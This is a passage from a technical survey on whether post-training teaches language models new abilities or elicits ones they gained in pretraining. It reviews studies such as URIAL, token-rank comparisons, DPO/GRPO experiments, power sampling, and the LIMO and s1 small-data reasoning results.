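The knowledge half of the hypothesis is a good description of where a chatbot's facts usually come from. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples contains very few facts compared with a pretraining corpus, and training on unfamiliar facts has drawbacks. But this half of the hypothesis is false as a limit on what fine-tuning can do. Both results are compatible with the claim that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, but not with the stricter "entirely".

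### Learning or slow elicitation

It is harder to tell when a model acquired a capability, because nobody can date a reasoning skill the way they can date a news story. Raghavendra and colleagues argue from the rise in benchmark scores as fine-tuning data grows, but they write that models can significantly improve their reasoning during post-training "or learn to apply it effectively". That wording leaves open the disputed question of whether post-training teaches models to reason or elicits an ability they already have.

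Two hypothetical models could both produce the fitted maths scores of roughly 35%, 48% and 62% at 100, 1,000 and 7,500 examples. Model A could solve 62% of the problems from the start if it worked carefully, but it usually gives a hasty wrong answer. Fine-tuning makes it work carefully in 57% of its attempts, then 77%, then all of them. Model B always works carefully but starts without most of the techniques and learns them as the number of examples grows. Fine-tuning slowly elicits an existing ability in A, whereas B learns a new one. Curve fitting can't distinguish these cases because the two curves are identical, and the models differ in what they could do before training.

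Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Eliciting an ability and teaching one can both raise accuracy as data grows, and both can start from the same score. They also describe a simple model in which a learner acquires the format of a task quickly, because there is little to learn, and the capability slowly. The GPT-4o error counts follow the same pattern. But they assume in the model that the slow part is capability, and they offer the model only as an illustration.

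There is still a decent argument for reading a long climb in scores as learning. If an ability is already in the model and ready for use, bringing it out shouldn't take thousands of examples. *Bits That Count* reports that when the ability is already there, a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. Scores that are still rising after 5,000 examples don't seem to fit that pattern.

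The fact-recall experiments, however, show that eliciting existing knowledge can depend heavily on the choice of fine-tuning examples, even with a training set about six times the size of LIMA's. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one model only on facts that it already recalled every time, and another on facts that it recalled with some prompts and missed with others. They tested both on different facts of the second kind. The first model got 60.1% right and the second 69.9%. Neither had seen the test facts in fine-tuning, so the extra gain of nearly 10 points almost certainly came from better use of knowledge acquired in pretraining. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style.

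How quickly a model learns a fact gives a hint about whether fine-tuning elicits or teaches it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the identifier codes of medical terms, and found that it learned codes faster when it already had partial knowledge of them. It had learned those codes by the tenth pass, but was still acquiring the others up to the twentieth. A curve of total scores combines both kinds of code, so a long climb may well consist of some quick elicitation followed by a lot of slow learning.

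Slow elicitation therefore remains a possible defence of the hypothesis. But Zhou and colleagues predicted that a small set of examples would be enough because the capabilities were already there. If maths needs thousands of examples, the claim about where capabilities come from may still be true, but the prediction that made it testable has failed for maths. In an undated summary of his work, Raghavendra acknowledges that many of a base model's capabilities are hidden and hard to use, so it is hard to say whether the model has learned them at all.

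### Form and function in reinforcement learning

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that SFT teaches format and reinforcement learning teaches ability. Good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model wouldn't have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does. Still, several studies have found something like a split between form and function when one stage follows the other.

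Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tunings with budgets of up to 20,000 examples, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths. Their main preference method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l), and minimises

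−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the frozen copy does. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

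With fewer than 1,000 examples, using the whole budget for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to use most of the data for preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. Dropping SFT altogether hurt results, above all in maths, where DPO on the base model brought little improvement. Using less than a tenth of the budget for SFT, rather than none, raised results on GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

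The researchers read 50 responses to see why. The base model often answered a maths problem with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt told it to go step by step. DPO encouraged some working, but it penalises large departures from the starting model, and for this model working in steps was one. Lowering β helped slightly. A little SFT beforehand moved the starting point, and training on preference pairs could then improve on it. The best split in maths was still only modestly better than SFT alone, so DPO accounts for little of the function. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, not from answers the model generates during training.

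In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately taught bad maths to OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with a billion parameters, before applying reinforcement learning with an automatic check. A program inserted one of six kinds of error into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division, and carried the wrong number through the later steps. The researchers varied the type of error, its place in the solution, the share of corrupted solutions and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. Including the clean set, this produced 361 versions of the training data.

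After SFT on each version, they applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), always using the uncorrupted problems. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem, eight in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The main measure was pass@2, the share of test problems for which at least one of two sampled answers is correct.

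SFT on clean solutions gave a score of 43.6%. When every solution was corrupted, the average was 13.8%. After GRPO, both reached about 60%, and the average at every level of corruption was within half a point of the clean result. The worst version scored almost zero after SFT but finished within 2 points of the clean result after GRPO.

Some of this recovery is easier than it sounds. The corrupted examples that lowered SFT scores most had correct working but a wrong final answer, so a model trained on them only has to correct its final answer.

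The researchers then removed nearly all the mathematics from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the model on as few as eight examples, each with a question, one line of working and an answer in the layout they wanted. In the corrupted examples, even the sum was wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

| Training before GRPO | Score after GRPO (pass@2, %) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Clean GSM8K solutions | 60.7 |
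| Eight correct sums | 60.9 |
| Eight nonsense sums | 69.3 |

A model can't learn arithmetic from nonsense sums like 655 + 115 = 26, so their benefit must come from their form. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model gets form from SFT and then discovers function during GRPO. They suspect that training on full solutions worked less well because long training on one way of reasoning narrows what the model tries later.

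There is no obvious reason why eight wrong sums should beat eight right ones by 8 points, so chance probably plays a large part with sets this small. Larger sets of sums, right or wrong, also beat the GSM8K solutions, which makes the general result more believable than the record score. The 35% for GRPO alone also partly reflects formatting, because the scoring program accepts an answer only in the exact layout. When the researchers allowed 32 attempts at each problem, the model without SFT solved 80.1%, and the others were less than 10 points ahead. The eight examples made success much more frequent, but the model could solve most of the problems without them, given enough attempts.

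"Discovers" may also overstate what GRPO did here. The base model solved 22% of the test problems on the first attempt before this training, so it already had some of the ability. Training on bad solutions may have hidden that ability without erasing it, and GRPO may then have restored it and built on it. The gains from GRPO's rewards are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the rising curve from fine-tuning on more examples.

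The clean split does not carry over to larger models either. Misra and colleagues found essentially no correlation between scores before and after GRPO. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on sound data. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the final score. The content of the solutions also mattered. When a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on the shortest solutions, its score rose faster during SFT than with a random selection but ended lower after reinforcement learning. If SFT supplied only a layout, that choice should have made little difference. The number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts before reinforcement learning predicted its final score much better than the SFT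 score did.

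## What a base model can do without further training: token comparisons, prompts and sampling

A rising score during training doesn't show how much the model could already do. If a base model shows an ability without further training, the ability can't have come from post-training. Several groups have therefore examined base models directly. Some compared a base model with its tuned version token by token. Others kept the parameters fixed and changed only the prompt, the first words of the answer or the sampling method.

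### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wanted more direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than LIMA's win rates. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and the answer so far, and ranks every possible next token.
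3. The researchers look up the tuned model's token in that ranking. They call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the tuned model replies "Sure! Boil it for seven minutes." With invented ranks, the comparison might look like this:

| Tuned model's token | Rank in the base model | Class |
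|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60 | shifted |
| ! | 2 | marginal |
| Boil | 3 | marginal |
| it | 1 | unshifted |
| for | 1 | unshifted |
| seven | 1 | unshifted |
| minutes | 1 | unshifted |
| . | 1 | unshifted |

Five of the eight positions are unshifted, and the only shifted token is a pleasantry. The fact the user wanted, "seven", is also the base model's top-ranked token at that position.

The real results followed the same pattern. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one tuned with RLHF and two with SFT alone, and reported that 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted. These were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In one answer about dogs, nearly all the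 tokens giving the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were unshifted. The differences between the base and tuned models also shrank as answers went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

This is good evidence where facts in chat answers are concerned. The base model could continue "Thank you for asking! The" with the right breed, even though nothing in that opening indicates it.

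### Why a few changed tokens can matter so much

The method's weakness is that the base model continues the tuned model's text at every position and never writes an answer of its own. Given only the question about the egg, it might not start with "Sure" or anything like it. It might add more questions about eggs, as GPT-3 did with the Moon landing, and never reach "seven". In that case, the one changed token in eight would make the difference between an answer and no answer.

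*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

In a chat reply the damage is usually limited, because there are many acceptable ways to finish an answer once it has begun, but in a long chain of thought it can be much greater. Suppose one token in a hundred is a decision where a wrong choice ruins the solution, and at these points the base model picks the right token 90% of the time and the tuned model 99%. A 200-token reply contains two such decisions, and the base model gets both right 81% of the time and the tuned model 98%. A 5,000-token chain of thought contains fifty, and the base model gets all fifty right in about 0.5% of attempts and the tuned model in about 61%.

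Both models rank the right token first at each of these decisions, so all of them would count as unshifted in a comparison of ranks. Real models sometimes correct an earlier mistake, which makes the drop less steep. Still, two models can agree on the top-ranked token almost everywhere and differ greatly in how many problems they solve. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that coding and mathematics may still need tuning.

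### A prompt in place of tuning

If tuning mostly changes how an answer starts and is laid out, a prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, URIAL, which stays the same whatever the user asks. The 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answers copy ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits, and a short summary. The third answer explains what is wrong with the request and offers constructive suggestions.

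To test URIAL, the researchers had GPT-4 score responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and had ChatGPT score safety on 200 harmful prompts. These are the averages:

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B (compressed) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

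Three examples can't teach a model about the subjects of 1,000 other prompts, so the content of these answers must have come from pretraining. The narrow wins over tuned models are less convincing, because URIAL prompts the base model to write in a style that GPT-4 is known to rate highly, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models and a harder test, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's first answer and its reply to a follow-up question, each from 1 to 10. On first answers, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned version in two of nine pairs, both involving base models from the original study. When the scores for both answers were averaged, URIAL scored lower in all nine pairs.

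OpenAI gave the researchers access to the base version of GPT-4. With URIAL, it scored 7.96 on first answers and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Most of the gap was in the follow-ups, which URIAL's examples don't include. LIMA also had trouble with follow-ups before its developers added 30 dialogues. Adding a second turn to URIAL's examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44 but barely helped Mistral-7B.

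Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than the prompt. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well under all the settings that Zhao and colleagues tried, so part of the benefit of tuning is that the model is less sensitive to poorly chosen sampling settings.

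Adding good examples to the prompt helped, but only up to somewhere between 10 and 30. The researchers also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using between 3 and 4,000 of them. With high-quality data, the two methods scored nearly the same on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

These results are fairly consistent with the hypothesis as an account of what a *small* amount of tuning does. It is harder to say what the official tuned models gained from their additional training. They may have learned something new, or a better prompt than URIAL, which nobody has found yet, may get the same results from the base models. A successful prompt shows that a base model has an ability, but failure is only weak evidence that the ability is missing.

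### Following instructions by accident

Hewitt and colleagues asked how little it takes to make a base model follow instructions. They compared each adapted model with a copy of the same base model tuned normally on LIMA's data, so differences in pretraining could not affect the result. An automated judge picked the better response, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

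| Adaptation of Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the LIMA-tuned copy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| LIMA's responses without the prompts | 43.3 |
| Grade-school maths solutions | 23.7 |
| Poems | 22.9 |
| Chess games | 2.1 |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4 |

Training a model only on responses cannot teach it which response belongs to which instruction. But a model trained this way performed nearly as well as the normally tuned copy, so the base model must already have been able to match responses to instructions. The researchers checked this by measuring how often the base model gives an instruction's real response a higher probability than another instruction's response. It did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned copy. A base model can apparently match a good answer to its question, but it gives good answers in general too little probability to generate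 them.

The model tuned on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The exception was the model tuned on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game.

For the last row of the table, the researchers multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a factor from three simple rules and rescaled the results:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

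where x is the text so far and w is a candidate for the next token. One rule makes it steadily more likely that the answer ends. The second penalises tokens that have already appeared. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout, for instance by making "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model often uses them to begin a needless refusal. Without any one of these rules the win rate fell to between 10% and 16%.

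This partly answers the researchers' own chess objection, because the change required for basic instruction following is simple as well as small. The same experiments mostly gave similar results on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, so instruction tuning hidden in Llama-2's pretraining probably doesn't explain them. The rules do not make a good assistant, though, since the rule-based model lost about three in four comparisons and many of its answers were coherent but not very useful.

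### How far a new output layer gets

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, replaced hand-written rules with the best shallow change they could train. Most of a language model's layers combine information from different parts of the text, and they end in a list of numbers, h. The output layer then multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze everything in the base model except this last step, and trained a correction ΔW so that the scores

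(W + ΔW) · h

gave next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. They count as superficial whatever this correction can reproduce, because it only affects how the model chooses words and leaves its processing of the text untouched.

By this standard, the safety training of Llama-2's chat models is superficial. On sets of harmful and toxic prompts, the new output layer eliminated unsafe answers as completely as full tuning did. On grade-school maths, it recovered more than half of the gain from full tuning. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 3.7%, the version with the new output layer 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.6%, 22.6% and 32.4%.

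One of the maths problems asks for the total cost of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just adds the three prices and answers $203. With the new output layer, it finds the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly adds them up to $894. The chat model makes no mistakes and answers $694.

Even when the base model is given the chat model's correct working, it ranks 8 first for the first digit of the total. This token isn't stylistic, and it decides the answer. If the base model ranked the chat model's digit, 6, second, Lin and colleagues' scheme would class the position as only marginal.

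Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves reasoning and the use of context, which seems a fair reading of the maths scores. It is debatable, though, whether every change to the output layer should count as "superficial", since that layer contains about 131 million numbers in Llama-2-7B.

### Token changes after reinforcement learning

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison for reasoning models, sorting tokens into the three classes from 2023. After GRPO, 95.1% of positions were unshifted and 0.2% were shifted. After SFT, the figures were 78.9% and 5.5%, very close to those for chat tuning. However, the Qwen3 models they started from had probably already been post-trained, which would leave GRPO less to change.

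In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, one with GRPO on maths problems and the other with SFT on a larger model's solutions to the same problems. On MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems, the base model scored 60.4%, the SFT copy 85.0% and the GRPO copy 87.8%. GRPO shifted tokens' ranks by less than one place on average and mostly affected logical connectives such as "But" and "So". SFT shifted tokens' ranks much further, including those of many tokens unrelated to the task.

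The two copies improved by similar amounts, so the number of shifted tokens can't measure how much a model has gained. Much of the wording a model picks up from SFT doesn't affect the answer, whereas GRPO trains the model on its own text and tends to keep its wording closer to the base model's.

To find out which changes matter, researchers at Alibaba swapped tokens between models while they were writing. *Sparse but Critical*, by the company's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, one with a cautious method, SimpleRL, and one with a less restrictive method, DAPO. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that the next-token probabilities were nearly identical to the base model's at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO. In the swapping experiment, one model wrote the answer, but the other chose the token wherever their probabilities differed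 by more than a set amount. These are the results on the AIME 2024 competition problems:

| Model writing the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 26 | under 8.3 |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45 | under 8.5 |

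Swapping in fewer than 30 of the base model's tokens erased all of SimpleRL's gains. Most of these tokens looked sensible in context. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was responsible.

At the positions where the models disagreed, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The Qwen team infers that RLVR mainly steers the model towards reasoning that the base model could already reach. That is plausible, but the base model may be able to reach an answer and still rarely produce it. If an answer depends on 38 choices with three candidates each, there are 3^38, or about 1.4 billion billion, possible combinations. Many of them may lead to a correct answer, but the base model rarely produces one by itself. It didn't have to in the experiment, because the trained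 model determined both where to intervene and what to write.

Two other studies also used a reasoning model to guide a base model. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) finds that disagreement between a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, and a stronger reasoning model is concentrated in about 8% of tokens, many of them related to planning. It then lets the reasoning model make only a few important decisions for the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the base model writes every token while the researchers adjust its internal activity to trigger particular kinds of reasoning. This hybrid matched models trained with reinforcement learning better than it matched models trained by distillation, which suggests that distillation had changed the reasoning itself and not just its timing.

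### Sampling from a sharper distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether a base model could match one trained with GRPO if they changed only how they sampled from it, without a guide.

Their starting point was the suspicion that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model, which means that it makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. If p(x) is the base model's probability of writing a complete answer x, one can sharpen it directly by sampling from

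p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers x′. With α = 1 this is ordinary sampling. Karan and Du used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from sampling at low temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. Ordinary sampling picks A 40% of the time. If sharpening means raising probabilities to the fourth power, low temperature compares 0.4^4 with 0.6^4 and picks A only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole answers compares 0.4^4 with 3 × 0.2^4 and picks A 84% of the time. It favours an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that is likely only because it leads to many less likely ones.

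Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample approximately without knowing that sum:

1. The model extends its answer by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

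   min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

   where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x.
4. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

No one tells the model whether its answer is right. The researchers compared this "power sampling" with GRPO on MATH problems, HumanEval (a programming benchmark) and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). The scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

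| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

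On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from GRPO. Low temperature alone recovered 67%, so a good part of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning comes from comparing it with a base model sampled at too high a temperature. On programming, power sampling did better than GRPO, but the GRPO model was trained only on maths.

The paper's most dramatic result, a lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on HumanEval, is less impressive than it looks because GRPO had made the model worse, lowering its score from 21.3% to 13.4%. The result also comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model.

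Power sampling also takes a lot of computation. Answers to MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, and the model had to generate nearly nine times as many to produce each one. This multiplier grows in proportion to the answer's length, so by the same formula a 10,000-token chain of thought would need about 130 times as many. GRPO does most of its extra computation during training and doesn't repeat it for every question. Later sampling methods are faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) removes the repeated rewriting and reports cutting delays more than tenfold. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on points where the model is uncertain. This made sampling up to 12.6 times faster, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with it.

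These results are better evidence of latent ability than the token swaps, because the whole answer comes from the base model's own probabilities. But they cover a limited range. The GRPO models' answers were also short, averaging 671 tokens, and the method can help only where the base model already gives good answers a relatively high probability. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes that mistake more frequent.

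### The first two tokens

An even simpler method is to write the first couple of tokens of the response for the model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Starting each response with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay" raised the Olmo-3-7B base model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning (RL). For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its RL-trained version.

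The researchers found these openings without using correct answers or a trained model. They took 20 openings that the base model was likely to write, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often.

Reinforcement learning seems to make models use the same openings without being prompted. It raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 14% to 65% in Olmo, and with "Alright," from 4% to 58% in Qwen. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were largely the same after that. Supplying the opening helped about as much as 100 steps of training for Olmo and 50 for Qwen, and further training with the opening fixed added little.

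"Okay" makes Olmo's answers longer, from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the improvement, because some other openings produced answers twice that long and scored below the model's normal level. The word also has to come early. In a separate test where the model scored 38% without help, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy to about 70%, while inserting it later lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

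The opening also has a large effect on safety, as the results on refusals suggest. Olmo gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests when the opening was "Okay" after two line breaks, and to 42.4% when it was "Okay," on the same line.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to Olmo's mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data. That data includes synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of the data and repeated mid-training on it. When made to start with "Chicken", the resulting model solved the problem it had been given and scored 37.2%, compared with 38.3% when it started with "Okay". A model trained without the replacement scored 2.4% with "Chicken", because it would invent a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one it was given.

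So the model writes a different kind of document depending on the opening, and one kind contains careful reasoning. This is very close to the 2023 idea that tuning selects a "subdistribution of formats", except that here the choice of format nearly doubles the maths score. But Olmo could reason before reinforcement learning partly because its developers had already trained it on the kind of reasoning that reinforcement learning encourages, so "learned in pretraining" is a less informative description than it was in 2023.

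Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that its training data may contain less reasoning of the right kind. They studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and note that training in several stages may add abilities that no opening brings out.

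## Very small training signals for reasoning

A well-chosen opening can bring out reasoning without any training, but most of the dispute has been about very small amounts of training. Zhou and colleagues had tuned LLaMA on 1,000 chat examples and argued that it already had the abilities it showed afterwards. In early 2025 other researchers made the same argument about competition mathematics. This was surprising because Raghavendra and colleagues had found that scores on much easier maths were still rising after thousands of examples.

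### 817 worked solutions

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, began with tens of millions of maths problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems that even strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often got wrong. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems. The solutions came from official answers, human experts and reasoning models including R1, and the researchers chose ones that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks of the results.

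They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on two much larger public sets. NuminaMath has fairly short worked solutions, and OpenThoughts has long ones written by R1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME is an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of ten tests |
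|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 72.8 |

Training on the 100,000 NuminaMath solutions made the model considerably worse, so the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect. The paper's most frequent comparison, "1% of the training data", is also less impressive than it sounds, because the larger dataset did harm.

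In a smaller but more revealing experiment in the paper, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on three sets of 500 problems, with solutions written by R1. The copy trained on old AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024. The copy trained on the easiest MATH problems scored roughly 35%, still twice the model's score before training. The model could presumably solve most of those easy problems already, and it can't have learned much advanced mathematics from them, so it must have learned largely R1's way of working.

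According to GAIR-NLP's project page, *LIMO* (2025), the researchers released a second version in July 2025 with 800 examples and a new model, and the revised paper puts the average at 78.1%. The page also reports that the first model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5 came out before that exam took place, so the starting model can't have seen its questions in training.

### The elicitation threshold

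Ye and colleagues generalise from these results to a "Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis", which holds that if a model has absorbed enough knowledge of a subject in pretraining, sophisticated reasoning "can emerge through minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations of cognitive processes". They use "elicitation threshold" to mean how much it takes to bring this reasoning out. They claim that the threshold depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show the model how to use it, rather than on the difficulty of the task.

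They also explain why nobody had done this in 2023. Models are now pretrained on far more mathematics. They report that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, while Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total. Models can also now write very long answers, which gives them room to work through problems.

On this view, the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1 is one way to search for reasoning that activates abilities the model already has. The paper describes choosing good solutions by hand as a more direct way.

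To test the part about knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500. They attribute the difference to better pretraining in Qwen2.5, which probably explains most of it. But the developer's post-training also differed between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining.

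A worse problem with the threshold is that Ye and colleagues offer no way to measure how complete a model's knowledge is before they train it. They can only infer that it was complete enough from whether training on 817 examples works. Until someone supplies that measurement, almost any result could fit the hypothesis, because a failure can be attributed to incomplete knowledge.

### A thousand solutions from Gemini

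Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, ran a very similar experiment at about the same time. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each. They removed badly formatted questions, and then nearly all those that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could answer. They chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions. Training the 32B model on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

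| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| s1K, the chosen set | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| The whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |

The difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single AIME problem, so the thousand examples did about as well as the whole pool, but no better. The two papers also report different scores for the same untrained model on the same 30 problems, 16.5% and 26.7%, so small differences on this test mean very little.

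The researchers also made the model reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rechecks the word after "Wait" is inserted and finds three. The method raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

More data may still help. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples made with R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. But R1 is a much stronger teacher than the version of Gemini that Muennighoff and colleagues used, so the extra 16 points could come from the number of examples or from their quality. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

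### From "few examples" to "already there"

Muennighoff and colleagues think their method works because the model saw a lot of reasoning in pretraining, so the ability is "already present" and fine-tuning "just activates it". They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes a little further and says the same experiment reveals that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights".

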